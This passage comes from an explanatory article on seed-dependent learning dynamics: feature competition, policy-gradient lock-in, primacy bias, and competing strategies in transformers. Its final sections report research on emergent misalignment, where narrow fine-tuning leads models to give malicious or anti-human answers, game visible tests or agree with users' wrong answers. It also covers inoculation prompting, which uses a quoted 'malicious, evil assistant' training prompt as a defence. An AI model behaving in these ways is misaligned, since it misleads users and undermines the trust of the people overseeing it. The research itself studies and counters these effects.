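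### Signs on ordinary data

Basins were visible in the loss on ordinary sentence pairs, so detecting that runs differ does not always require separating inputs, although finding out how the difference affects behaviour still requires them.

A string of brackets breaks the nesting rule if, at any point, it has had more closing brackets than opening ones. Li and colleagues found that some of their bracket transformers had an attention head that gave consistently more or less weight to the positions where this happened. Networks that showed this pattern on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on strings where the two rules disagree.

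When Li and colleagues disabled these heads, they found that some types had supported the nesting rule and others had suppressed it. Of the networks with heads that tracked nesting, 81% had one type, 9% had another and 8% had both, so networks could reach the same rule in different ways.

A network's behaviour on separating inputs can also come from a rule that it doesn't use on ordinary inputs. Some one-layer networks trained without weight decay accepted a badly nested string if it began with an opening bracket. On ordinary strings, this rule would accept half of the invalid ones, but these networks made almost no such mistakes. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early training and that the networks had learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs.

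### Colour, shape and the wrong pair of features

With a separating input, researchers can test only the features they have thought of. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Di Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents (networks that choose actions) for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agents generally went to the gem, which suggests that they had learned the line's colour rather than its shape.

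In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler maze. They used 100 seeds for each experiment with the yellow line and tested every agent on 1,000 new mazes. They treated choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference, because agents walked over even an invisible object in about 20% of mazes.

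Most agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. The seed seemed to determine whether an agent followed colour or shape.

The agents turned out to differ for a simpler reason, which is the colour channel they use to find the yellow line. An agent receives each image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green, so it can learn to use either one. If it relies on the red channel, a green line is hard to see, so it goes to the gem. If it relies on the green channel, a green line looks just like the yellow line from training.

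To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 more agents on black backgrounds and let them choose between a red and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that these agents used both channels. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often agents chose the yellow gem over a red line.

The original agents were probably so consistent because of the background textures. These were unevenly distributed across the colour channels, which may have made one channel more available than the other. On a black background, the two channels were almost equally available, and the seed had more influence.

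Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and still found its way efficiently.

### One peak or two

Scores can vary widely between seeds because each run adopts one of two features, which produces two peaks in the distribution of scores, or because every run uses both features to varying degrees, which produces one broad peak. Researchers need to report more than the mean to distinguish these cases.

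*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports both patterns in transformers trained to turn English statements into questions. The training questions fitted both the rule that moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and the rule that moves the main clause's auxiliary verb. On sentences where only the main-clause rule is right, the scores of 80 three-layer networks formed a single peak near 70%. Most of the 80 six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

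If 56 of the 80 six-layer networks had scored 100% and the other 24 had scored 0%, their mean would also have been 70%. That mean would be fairly close to the typical three-layer network's score, but no six-layer network would have scored near it. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the three-layer networks lacked the capacity to apply either rule consistently. In the two-feature model, depth also turns small leads into winner-take-all outcomes, but the experiment does not test whether that happened in these networks.

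A capability can appear in some training runs and not in others. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks never succeeded. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers, alongside failures, and the share of successes then rose gradually with depth. Someone who trained only one network of each size might see ability jump at a certain size and conclude that the task requires a network that large, when a smaller one could also succeed with a different seed.

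They found a similar split in Qwen2.5, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters. They reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times, and each time continued training on a mixture of news text and multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were questions, one group of runs scored near 0% because they did not answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. When more than 20% were questions, all the runs scored about 25% or higher. With a model three times as large, all the runs reached that level with only 10% questions. The runs shared most of their pretrained weights, so complete training runs may differ more.

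The training loss gave no sign of the two groups, since it formed one smooth peak over the 80 seeds.

Accuracy across runs can have two peaks even when the networks' reliance on each feature does not. Suppose brightness and shape give equally strong but opposite signals on every test picture. A network that gives brightness a weight of 0.51 and shape 0.49 follows brightness every time, and one with the weights reversed always follows shape. Runs whose weights cluster around 0.5 would split between 0% and 100% accuracy, even though slightly fainter brightness signals would change many of the answers. A continuous score, such as the loss or the logit, avoids this problem.

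Zhao and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using the loss and still found two peaks. They also used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the observed scores are from the closest single-peaked distribution. For the language model trained on 10% questions, a single-peaked distribution would produce a difference this large less than once in 1,000 times.

Published summary figures can sometimes give a clue without the individual scores. For a given mean and range, the standard deviation is largest when every run is at one end of the range. It then equals

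√((mean − lowest) × (highest − mean)).

For the BERT runs on swapped subjects and objects, this is √(19 × 47), or about 30 points. The actual value was 17 points, so many runs must have had intermediate scores. This fits the gradual relation that Juneja and colleagues found between basins and behaviour, though the scores could still form two overlapping peaks.

An experiment with only a few seeds can miss one of the peaks. If one run in ten adopts the rarer feature, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it, and a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes 29 runs. If the result occurs in only one run in 500, the same chance takes about 1,500 runs.

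## Early experience and lock-in in reinforcement learning

A network learning from a fixed set of labelled pictures is trained on all of them, whichever feature it relies on, so the evidence for a neglected feature stays in the data. In reinforcement learning, the network's behaviour determines what data it gets. An agent that stops taking one route through a maze gets no more evidence about where that route leads, so an early preference can keep the agent from collecting the evidence that would correct it.

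A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and the reward is a number that scores the result. Training raises the probability of actions that bring a high reward. Exploration means trying actions that the policy doesn't currently favour. On-policy algorithms learn only from what the current policy has just done, while others store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. With both kinds of algorithm, the seed also affects which actions the agent tries.

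### Two arms with equal rewards

The simplest case is a bandit, in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms. Suppose there are two arms and both always give a reward of 1. The policy has a logit for each arm, and the probability *p* of picking arm 1 is the sigmoid of the gap between the logits, arm 1's minus arm 2's. *Small steps no more* (2025) analyses REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm, in bandits like this. With learning rate *h*, the gap rises by 2*h*(1 − *p*) after the agent picks arm 1 and falls by 2*hp* after it picks arm 2.

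The policy picks arm 1 with probability *p*, so the average change is 2*hp*(1 − *p*) − 2*hp*(1 − *p*) = 0. But the size of the changes depends on *p*, as the table shows for *h* = 0.1.

| Probability of arm 1 | Rise after arm 1 | Fall after arm 2 | Standard deviation of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.002 | 0.198 | 0.02 |

When arm 1 has a probability of 0.99, the policy picks arm 2 about once in 100 steps, and the fall in the gap on that step cancels the 99 small rises from picking arm 1. The gap moves slowly when one arm dominates, so it spends most of its time in that state. In a small-step approximation, one arm has a probability above 99% after 10,000 steps in about six runs out of ten, and fewer than one run in ten still has both arms above 10%. The arms give the same reward, so nothing about them explains which one is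 ahead. The maze agents that could find a yellow line by either its red or its green channel faced a similar tie.

The lead lasts a long time but is not permanent. After *t* choices of arm 1 in a row, the probability of arm 2 is about 1/(2*ht*). Summed over *t*, these probabilities grow without limit, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … does, so the policy will eventually pick arm 2 again. *Small steps no more* proves more generally that the policy keeps returning to at least two arms at any constant learning rate.

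One arm would still tend to get far ahead if both gave a reward of −1. Although choosing an arm would then make it less likely to be chosen again, the changes in the gap would have the same average and spread as before. But many algorithms subtract a baseline, such as an estimate of the average reward, from the reward before each update. With rewards of 1 and a baseline of 1, every update would be zero and the policy would stay where it started.

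### Updates that commit for good

Natural policy gradient corrects each step for how strongly the logits affect the policy. In a bandit, this means dividing the reward by the probability of the chosen arm. The gap then rises by *h*/*p* after arm 1 and falls by *h*/(1 − *p*) after arm 2. The average change is again zero, but each step is at least *h*, no matter how probable the chosen arm already is.

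After *t* choices of arm 1 in a row from an even start, the probability of picking arm 2 is therefore at most e^(−*ht*). These probabilities have a finite sum, so the policy may never pick arm 2 again. For *h* = 0.1, the policy always has at least a 0.2% chance of picking only the leading arm from then on. Since this holds at every step, each run eventually settles on one arm for good. From an even start, a run is equally likely to settle on either arm.

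The policy can even settle on a worse arm. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied natural policy gradient on two arms that pay 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, the reward minus the baseline is positive even for the arm that pays 0, so picking that arm makes the policy more likely to pick it again. They trained 100 policies for 200 steps at each of three step sizes, and the share that got stuck on the worse arm rose with step size, from 5% to 14% to 22%. They also proved a lower bound on the chance that the policy never picks the better arm. If that arm starts with a probability of 27% and the step size is 0.5, the bound is 38%.

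Lock-in depends on more than noise in the gradient. In a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, Chung and colleagues proved that the baseline with the least noise can leave the policy stuck on the second-best arm, while a noisier baseline always leads to the best arm. The low-noise baseline can be below 0.7, in which case picking the second-best arm makes the policy more likely to pick it again. They call such updates committal. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) likewise suggests that baselines may help more by making updates less committal than by reducing noise.

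Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this idea into a measure, the committal rate. The rate is α if the probability of the other arms shrinks like 1/*t*^α when the agent picks the same arm forever. They proved that an algorithm with a rate above 1 for any inferior arm isn't guaranteed to reach the best one. REINFORCE has a rate of exactly 1, and natural policy gradient has an infinite rate.

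Without outside information about which arm is best, an algorithm that is certain to find it can approach it no faster than 1/*t*, and a faster algorithm must sometimes fail. Mei and colleagues argue that this trade-off explains why popular algorithms such as PPO, which they describe as based on natural policy gradient, give such different results with different seeds. It also explains why running several seeds and keeping the best works well. If one run in five fails, three independent runs will all fail less than 1% of the time.

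The theory assumes positive, noiseless rewards and does not establish what effect PPO's limits on update size have. So it shows that seed sensitivity can arise without a neural network, but not that this mechanism is the main cause in practice.

### When one arm is slightly better

If arm 1 gives Δ more reward than arm 2, the logit gap under REINFORCE rises by 2*h*Δ*p*(1 − *p*) per step on average. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.01 when the better arm has a probability of 1%. The gap therefore rises about 25 times more slowly when the policy has drifted this far toward the worse arm than when it is evenly split.

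REINFORCE does eventually correct an early preference for a worse arm. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proved that it finds the best arm with a small enough constant learning rate, and *Small steps no more* extended this to any constant learning rate. The latter theorem assumes that no two arms have the same average reward, and it concerns the limit of endless training. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the result to policies that compute their logits from shared features, under conditions on those features.

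*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) considers a bandit with one best arm, a second arm whose reward is Δ lower than the best, and others whose reward is 1 lower. At first the policy mainly moves probability away from the bad arms. Unless the learning rate is very small, nearly all of that probability goes to one of the two good arms at random. By the time the bad arms have negligible probability, the best arm's probability may also be almost zero, and the correction has to start from there.

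With only two arms, a learning rate just below Δ is small enough to avoid large losses. In Lattimore's example, the rate must be of order Δ², so for Δ = 0.1 the limit drops from about 0.1 to the order of 0.01. With a larger rate, the expected loss grows in proportion to the length of training over very long runs. The best two arms are nearly tied in the sense used for features, and the clearly inferior arms widen the range of gaps that count as a near-tie.

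Lattimore doubts that three arms are enough to produce the effect. His proofs use continuous time, but *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) extends his positive result to discrete steps, with a similar limit on the learning rate.

### Learning one task at a time

Most agents have to act well in several situations, and progress in one can delay progress in another. In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analysed an example with two situations and two actions. Suppose an agent should press the left button when a light is red and the right one when it is green. The policy has a separate weight for each light and a shared weight that favours one button under both lights.

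Let *J*₁ and *J*₂ be the probabilities of the correct press under each light. With exact average updates,

*J*₁′ = 2*J*₁²(1 − *J*₁)² − *J*₁(1 − *J*₁)*J*₂(1 − *J*₂),

and *J*₂ follows the same equation with the subscripts exchanged. The negative term comes from the shared weight. If *J*₁ is 0.2 and *J*₂ is 0.05, then *J*₁ grows at a rate of 0.044 while *J*₂ falls at a rate of 0.003. While both are small, the weaker skill gets worse whenever the other is more than about twice as likely to succeed.

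A supervised learner is told the right button every time, so the push towards it is 1 − *J*. An on-policy agent gets a reward only when it presses the right button, so the average push has an extra factor of *J*, making it *J*(1 − *J*). When *J* is small, *J*'s own contribution to growth is therefore proportional to *J*². The two-feature model approached this quadratic growth only with very many layers, but here the feedback from behaviour to data produces it without any hidden layer.

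Once the agent has learned to act correctly under one light, it learns slowly under the other. If it is right 99% of the time under one light and 1% under the other, its total performance improves more than 600 times as slowly as when it is right 50% of the time under both. Schaul and colleagues use the term "ray interference" for the combination of interference and self-generated data. In simulations with eight situations, most runs learned the later ones one at a time, and each plateau in performance lasted much longer than the one before.

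The plateaus disappeared when the researchers gave each situation separate weights, trained with supervised labels, or let the agent choose its actions uniformly at random. Making 10% of the actions random also removes the condition that creates the trap, because the agent then sometimes gets the neglected situation right by chance.

In the two-light model, the initial weights can determine which light the agent learns first, but it eventually learns both. Ray interference therefore delays learning without preventing it, although a run that stops on a plateau looks the same as one that is permanently stuck. Schaul and colleagues suspect that similar plateaus occur in Atari games, where an agent has to learn several skills at once. They also note that some complex agents show no plateaus, and that averaging learning curves over many runs can hide them.

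### Too much training on early data

A replay buffer weakens the link between current behaviour and training data, but it gives early experience more influence. Suppose an algorithm draws one item per step at random from everything it has collected so far. Over a million steps, it will on average draw the item from step 1,000 about seven times and the item from step 500,000 less than once.

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) tested an extreme case. The agent controlled a simulated four-legged robot and learned with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an algorithm that uses a replay buffer. After collecting only 100 data points, the agent trained on them for 100,000 updates and then continued normally. It still had not recovered after collecting almost a million new data points.

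The agent also performed poorly with milder overtraining, at a replay ratio of nine updates per environment step instead of this algorithm's usual one. Nikishin and colleagues then gave all the data the agent had collected to a new network with random weights. The new network improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance, so the failed agent had collected enough useful experience but could not learn from it.

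To remedy this, they reset some or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. After each reset, performance drops and then recovers within a few thousand steps, often to a higher level. The table shows the average of the middle half of scores for three algorithms, each at its best settings with and without resets.

| Algorithm and tasks | Without resets | With resets |
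|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots seen through a camera | 569 | 762 |

The uncertainty ranges for SAC overlap, but those for the other two do not. Resets helped most at high replay ratios, more than doubling SAC's performance at 32 updates per step. They made little difference on tasks that the agent already learned reliably.

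Resets helped even when the new weights came from the same seed as the old ones, so unlucky initial weights can't be the main problem. Emptying the replay buffer was very harmful. Resets helped by removing the effect of early training on the weights, and the early data could stay in the buffer.

### Three causes that look alike

An agent that stops improving may have overfitted its early data, lost plasticity (the ability to learn anything new), or explored too narrowly to find anything better. All three produce a flat learning curve, but three tests should distinguish them.

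| Cause | New network, same data | Old network, better data | Old network, unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to early data | Learns well | Struggles | Learns normally |
| Loss of plasticity | Learns well | Struggles | Learns slowly |
| Narrow exploration | Also fails | Recovers | Learns normally |

Nikishin and colleagues ran the test in the first column, and its result rules out narrow exploration as the main cause in their robot task. They found a similar case in a task where an agent had to swing up a pole and was rewarded only for success. About 2% of the attempts in the agent's buffer had reached the goal, even though the agent seemed never to have discovered the solution.

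That test cannot separate overfitting from lost plasticity, and resets should help with both. Nikishin and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks gradually became less able to represent new functions while learning from their own changing estimates of future reward. They conjecture that this effect amplifies the influence of the first data. If so, the two causes would occur together.

*SimBa* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) attributes a different failure to overfitting. An ordinary network performed worse on simulated humanoid tasks as the researchers enlarged it from 0.1 to 17 million weights. A network with normalized inputs, layer normalization (a rescaling of internal signals) and skip connections improved with size. Lee and colleagues explain this improvement by a stronger simplicity bias, because these components make an untrained network compute smoother functions, and architectures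 with smoother functions scored higher. But the components also keep signals and gradients at a workable size, so they could equally be preserving plasticity.

Weights can also stop adapting because the training steps have become too small. This happened in Pawlak's image networks until he reset the learning rate. An experimenter who resets a network and its learning rate together can't tell which reset mattered.

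The clearest evidence that narrow exploration alone can cause lock-in comes from bandits. Lattimore's policy has one logit per arm, no hidden layers and no stored data, so it can't overfit a replay buffer or have hidden units stop responding. When it stays with the second-best arm for a long time, the only explanation is that it rarely tries the best one.

### Language models that settle on one format

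A policy's entropy, the sum of −*p* ln *p* over its possible actions, measures how evenly it spreads probability among them. An even choice between two actions has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split has 0.06. In the bandit with equal rewards, entropy therefore usually falls a long way, even though neither arm is better. Chung and colleagues found that policies lost entropy faster with a lower baseline than with a higher one. A language model is also a policy, whose actions are the next pieces of text. If its entropy falls too far, it produces few alternative answers to learn from during training.

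In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) traced this narrowing to particular parts of the training data. They trained language models from scratch so that they knew everything in the training data, which included three collections of solved mathematics problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as code in two recognizable styles, and OpenMathInstruct2 contains solutions in ordinary language. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on school-level word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

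A model with 150 million parameters began by writing in a mixture of all three formats. Within one pass through the problems, it was writing almost everything in the TinyGSM style, and its accuracy rose most during that switch. But the chance that at least one of 64 attempts would be correct fell slightly towards the end of training.

A calculation shows how both can happen. Suppose a model uses two formats equally often, and on one hard problem only the format that is less successful overall works, in one in ten of the attempts that use it. The chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts is then 96%, but it falls to zero if the model drops that format because the other does better on most problems.

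The model did not always settle on the format that was most common at the start, or on the most accurate one. In one mixture, 62% of the initial answers used the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% the TinyGSM style, yet the model switched to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The initial shares of the two formats were similar and TinyGSM was still more accurate, but the model switched to OpenMathInstruct1 and ended with lower accuracy.

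A two-armed bandit with fixed rewards doesn't explain that outcome, because its average update always favours the better arm. But the model's accuracy in a format can improve with practice, so a format it uses more often may overtake one that started out better. This would be a form of the feedback in ray interference, but the experiment didn't test it.

Model size also affected which format came to dominate. With the same three collections, a model with 1 billion parameters settled on ordinary language, although at the start it used that format least often and was most accurate in the TinyGSM format. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model had more capacity to reason correctly in words, while the smaller one depended on the simpler structure of code. The results show that data and model size can both change the dominant format, but not how often chance does, because these comparisons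 did not vary the seed.

Some of the narrowing was in choices that seem irrelevant to the reward. One model, trained only on TinyGSM, at first used both single and double quotation marks around its comments, then settled on one kind. The choice should not affect the answer, so this resembles the bandit with equal rewards, unless one style happened to accompany better solutions in the training data.

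The training method affected how far the narrowing went. With a stronger penalty for departing from the original model, the trained model still gave some answers in ordinary language. Its single-answer accuracy was about the same as with the weaker penalty, and its success rate over 64 attempts no longer fell. Expert iteration, which collects correct answers and then retrains the original model on them, shifted the formats only mildly but improved accuracy less. Zhao and colleagues think the shift was smaller because each round restarts from the original model and its mixture of formats.

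## Competing strategies in language model training

The language models that settled on one answer format in reinforcement learning had learned all their formats beforehand. Strategies can also compete while a network is still learning them. A strategy is a whole procedure for producing an answer, and two strategies may use the same input and some of the same weights. This competition is easiest to study in small transformers, where researchers can write down the possible strategies and test which one a network follows.

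### Answering from the prompt or from memory

A language model can often do a new task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model can also answer from information it stored in its weights during training.

Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends only on the current one, according to a table of probabilities. They fixed a set of between 4 and 2,048 chains, each with ten possible symbols, and drew each 512-symbol training sequence from one of them.

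A network can predict the next symbol by retrieval, working out which known chain produced the sequence and using that chain's table. It can also use inference, estimating the probabilities from the sequence alone. Either approach can rely on counts of single symbols or of neighbouring pairs, so there are four algorithms. Only inference from pairs works well on chains that were not in the training set.

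To find out which algorithm a network used, Park and colleagues shuffled the symbols, which harms only an algorithm that uses pairs of symbols. They also checked whether the network's predictions for a new chain were closer to the training chains than to other random chains. They then fitted a weighted mixture of the four algorithms to the network's predictions, and it matched them almost perfectly.

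The networks ended up using retrieval when trained on few chains and inference when trained on many. With 64 chains, a network first made inferences from single symbols and then from pairs. After about 1,000 training steps, it slowly switched to retrieval from pairs. As a result, its error on new chains fell and later rose.

Inference dominated at first, but retrieval replaced it because retrieval was more accurate on the training chains. After 50 symbols, a network that relies on inference has seen each symbol about five times, too few to estimate ten probabilities well. The same 50 symbols are enough to tell 64 random chains apart. Inference therefore leaves some error that retrieval can remove, so the training signal for retrieval never disappears. This link to gradient starvation is an interpretation, since Park and colleagues compare the algorithms' losses and not their gradients.

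Data and architecture strongly affected which algorithm the network learned. A network four times as wide needed 16 times as many chains before inference from pairs appeared, probably because it could memorize the tables more easily. With two symbols instead of ten, inference from pairs almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.

The loss on the training chains fell smoothly through these changes and barely reflected them. Biderman and colleagues cite a similar result by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who found that a smooth overall loss can hide abrupt gains in particular skills.

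### Rivals that share parts

Competing strategies can also help each other. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to predict the label of a handwritten character after seeing two others with their labels. One of those two was always the same kind of character as the one to be labelled, and each of the 12,800 kinds kept its label throughout training.

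The network could find the matching character in the prompt and copy its label. It could also memorize which label belonged to the third character and look for that label in the prompt, ignoring the character next to it. To tell these strategies apart, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in the prompt. A network that matches characters then gives the swapped label, and one that uses the memorized label gives the original.

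The matching strategy dominated at first. Between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, the balance shifted to the memory strategy, which eventually took over completely.

Both strategies used the same second layer, which finds the right label and copies it to the output. This layer hardly changed during the switch. The first layer initially connected each label to the character before it, but later each position attended mainly to itself.

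When Singh and colleagues randomized the labels so that only matching could work, the network got stuck on a long plateau. If starvation were the only effect, the network should have learned faster, because removing a competing strategy leaves more error for the remaining one to correct. The shared layer explains the plateau. The network learned quickly once the researchers gave it a fixed second layer and output weights from a run that had ended with the memory strategy.

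After a network had fully learned the memory strategy on data that allowed only that strategy, it did not learn matching when the data allowed both. Only a partly learned memory strategy therefore helps a network learn matching. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

Their mathematical model represents each strategy as a product of three vectors. Matching uses **a**, **b** and **c**, and memory uses **d**, **b** and **c**, so **b** and **c** stand for the shared layer. If *L*₁ and *L*₂ are the errors of matching and memory, the loss is

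(*L*₁ + μ)*L*₂ + α|**a**|²|**d**|².

The last term penalizes keeping both **a** and **d**. The vector **d** has more entries than **a** and takes longer to learn. The constant μ makes matching slightly worse in the long run, because the loss cannot reach zero through *L*₁ alone.

The gradient for **d** contains the factor *L*₁ + μ. If *L*₁ starts at 1 and μ is 0.1, this factor drops from 1.1 to 0.1 once the network has learned matching. The network then learns the memory strategy more slowly, but that strategy can still take over. If μ is zero, the factor falls to zero and matching stays in place. The equation therefore describes a form of gradient starvation, although Singh and colleagues describe the process as a race.

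The model suggests that the faster strategy will last if it is also as accurate as its rival. Matching was at a disadvantage because the two drawings of the same character differed. When Singh and colleagues made them identical, the matching strategy persisted. It also showed no sign of fading during the run in a 12-layer transformer. No one has tested whether large language models trained on ordinary text go through the same replacement.

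### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning a large model can create a different kind of competition, between learning a behaviour for one situation and learning it for all situations. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code also became more likely to express anti-human views in unrelated conversations. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

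Data that seem harmless can have the same effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes, such as liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The model became more misaligned in general, but fine-tuning on popular tastes did not cause this.

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset can change a model's behavior on other subjects too. Suppose every fine-tuning example gives bad medical advice. Let *b* be the change in the model's tendency to give bad advice on any subject, and *w* an extra change on medical questions only. The examples are all medical, so they determine only the sum *b* + *w*. Both numbers get the same gradient, so if they start at zero, each accounts for half of the change on medical questions. The model then shifts half as far on questions about cars as on medical ones.

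A purely narrow solution (*b* = 0) fits the data equally well, but *b*² + *w*² is twice as large, so weight decay disfavors it. If pretraining has made the general tendency easier to change, so that each unit of *b* has three times the effect on the output, the general change supplies 90% of the total. In this model, the result depends on availability and inductive bias, not on the seed.

Several findings fit the idea that the broad solution is the default:

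- Tan and colleagues suggest that it may be more "stable", an idea they attribute to Turner and colleagues.
- According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), Turner, Soligo and their colleagues found the effect across model families and sizes. It occurred even with a single rank-1 adapter, a very small addition to the weights that acts along one direction.
- Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset to look for other solutions. They found no strong run that was better aligned in general and had a similar or lower training loss.
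- They could also predict how misaligned a model's answers would be from its internal response to each question before the narrow fine-tuning.

Tan and colleagues changed only the prompts in the training data and produced models that still wrote insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers elsewhere. Narrow solutions therefore exist, and a lack of capacity does not explain why ordinary fine-tuning misses them.

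There is little direct evidence on how much the outcome varies with the random seed. Tan and colleagues report averages over only three fine-tuning runs per setting, all from the same pretrained model, so they could easily have missed a rare narrow solution.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced misalignment from narrow data, but found that it depended heavily on minor properties of the examples. A few well-behaved examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but this was largely because the answers differed in length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

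The measurements are uncertain too. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that misalignment scores for the same answers shift substantially with the choice of judge or threshold. It describes the reason for the broad generalization as still contested.

### Asking for the unwanted trait

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned models with prompts that asked for the trait they did not want, a method they call inoculation prompting. They put an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before each training example and removed it at test time. This one instruction almost eliminated the emergent misalignment that three narrow datasets otherwise caused.

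The method can also separate two traits that always occur together. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. An instruction to use capitals had the reverse effect.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a shortcut like those in the image experiments. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, every review that mentioned ambiance had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a lower one. The test data reversed this relation. Instructing the model during training, but not testing, to rate reviews about ambiance higher restored most of the accuracy lost to the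 shortcut.

They also reduced toxic replies, code that passes only the visible tests, and agreement with users' wrong answers. Small changes in wording could make a large difference. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well against agreement with wrong answers, but it was much less effective when "Respond" replaced "Behave".

### Does the prompt remove the training signal?

Tan and colleagues propose that the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure on the model to change in general. This plausibly resembles gradient starvation, except that the prompt accounts for the examples instead of a feature the network has learned.

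Suppose a model's logit for showing a trait is −4 without the instruction and +4 with it. The push towards the trait is one minus its probability, or 0.98 without the instruction and 0.02 with it, so the push is about 55 times weaker at the start of training with the instruction. As with a starved feature, the general tendency to show the trait could still develop slowly. In preliminary experiments, Wichers and colleagues found signs that inoculation worked less well after more training steps, though they suspect training had changed how the model understood the instruction.

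In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), Bergen and colleagues write a similar idea as an equation. They treat training examples as evidence of a reward that the model should learn to pursue. With an inoculation prompt, the reward left to explain a response falls by

β × log(probability with the prompt / probability without it),

where both probabilities come from the model before training and β sets the scale. If the prompt raises a response's probability from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, the reward falls by 4.6β.

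This account predicts that instructions that elicit a trait more strongly before training protect against it better. Wichers and colleagues found correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 between elicitation and protection in four comparisons. In a fifth, none of the instructions made the model write code just for the visible tests before training, but they still reduced that behaviour after training. This result counts against the account, unless the instructions made such code more probable but still too rare to appear in the samples.

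To test whether the prompt's meaning matters, Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B that "Bob" speaks Spanish and "Alice" writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well as a direct instruction to speak Spanish, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect than an instruction to use capitals.

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on malicious answers and scored the model's resulting maliciousness from 0 to 100. They measured the training signal directly by calculating how closely the gradient's push aligned with a direction in the model's internal activity that separates malicious from harmless answers. A positive value means training pushes the model towards maliciousness. They also tested preventative steering, which adds this direction to the model's activity during training and removes it afterwards.

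| Training condition | Loss per token at the start | Push towards the trait at the start | Trait score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 3.703 | 0.0122 | 91.7 |
| Inoculation, one of three prompts per example | 3.358 | 0.0023 | 31.6 |
| Neutral prompts | 3.831 | 0.0145 | about 87 |
| Preventative steering | 3.968 | −0.0214 | 33.3 |

The inoculation prompts lowered the loss and brought the gradient's push along this direction close to zero, as the account predicts. But Grant and colleagues then removed that part of the gradient. In runs of one epoch, the model without a defence still acquired the trait, and its score fell only from 90.0 to 89.6. With inoculation, the score fell from 1.2 to 1.1. Inoculation therefore cannot protect the model by weakening the push along this one direction.

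The broader account could still be right, because the model might learn the trait through other directions that the prompt also affects. Grant and colleagues measured the loss over whole answers, not just on the words that express malice. Preventative steering can protect a model while raising its loss, so not every defence needs to lower the loss.

If inoculation only removes the signal for learning a trait, it should not undo a trait that a model already has. In a model already trained to be malicious, the three prompts changed the score by only 0.7 points compared with further training without a defence, whereas steering lowered it by 61. In a less malicious model, a single fixed prompt lowered the score by 4.8 points.

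### A trait tied to its prompt

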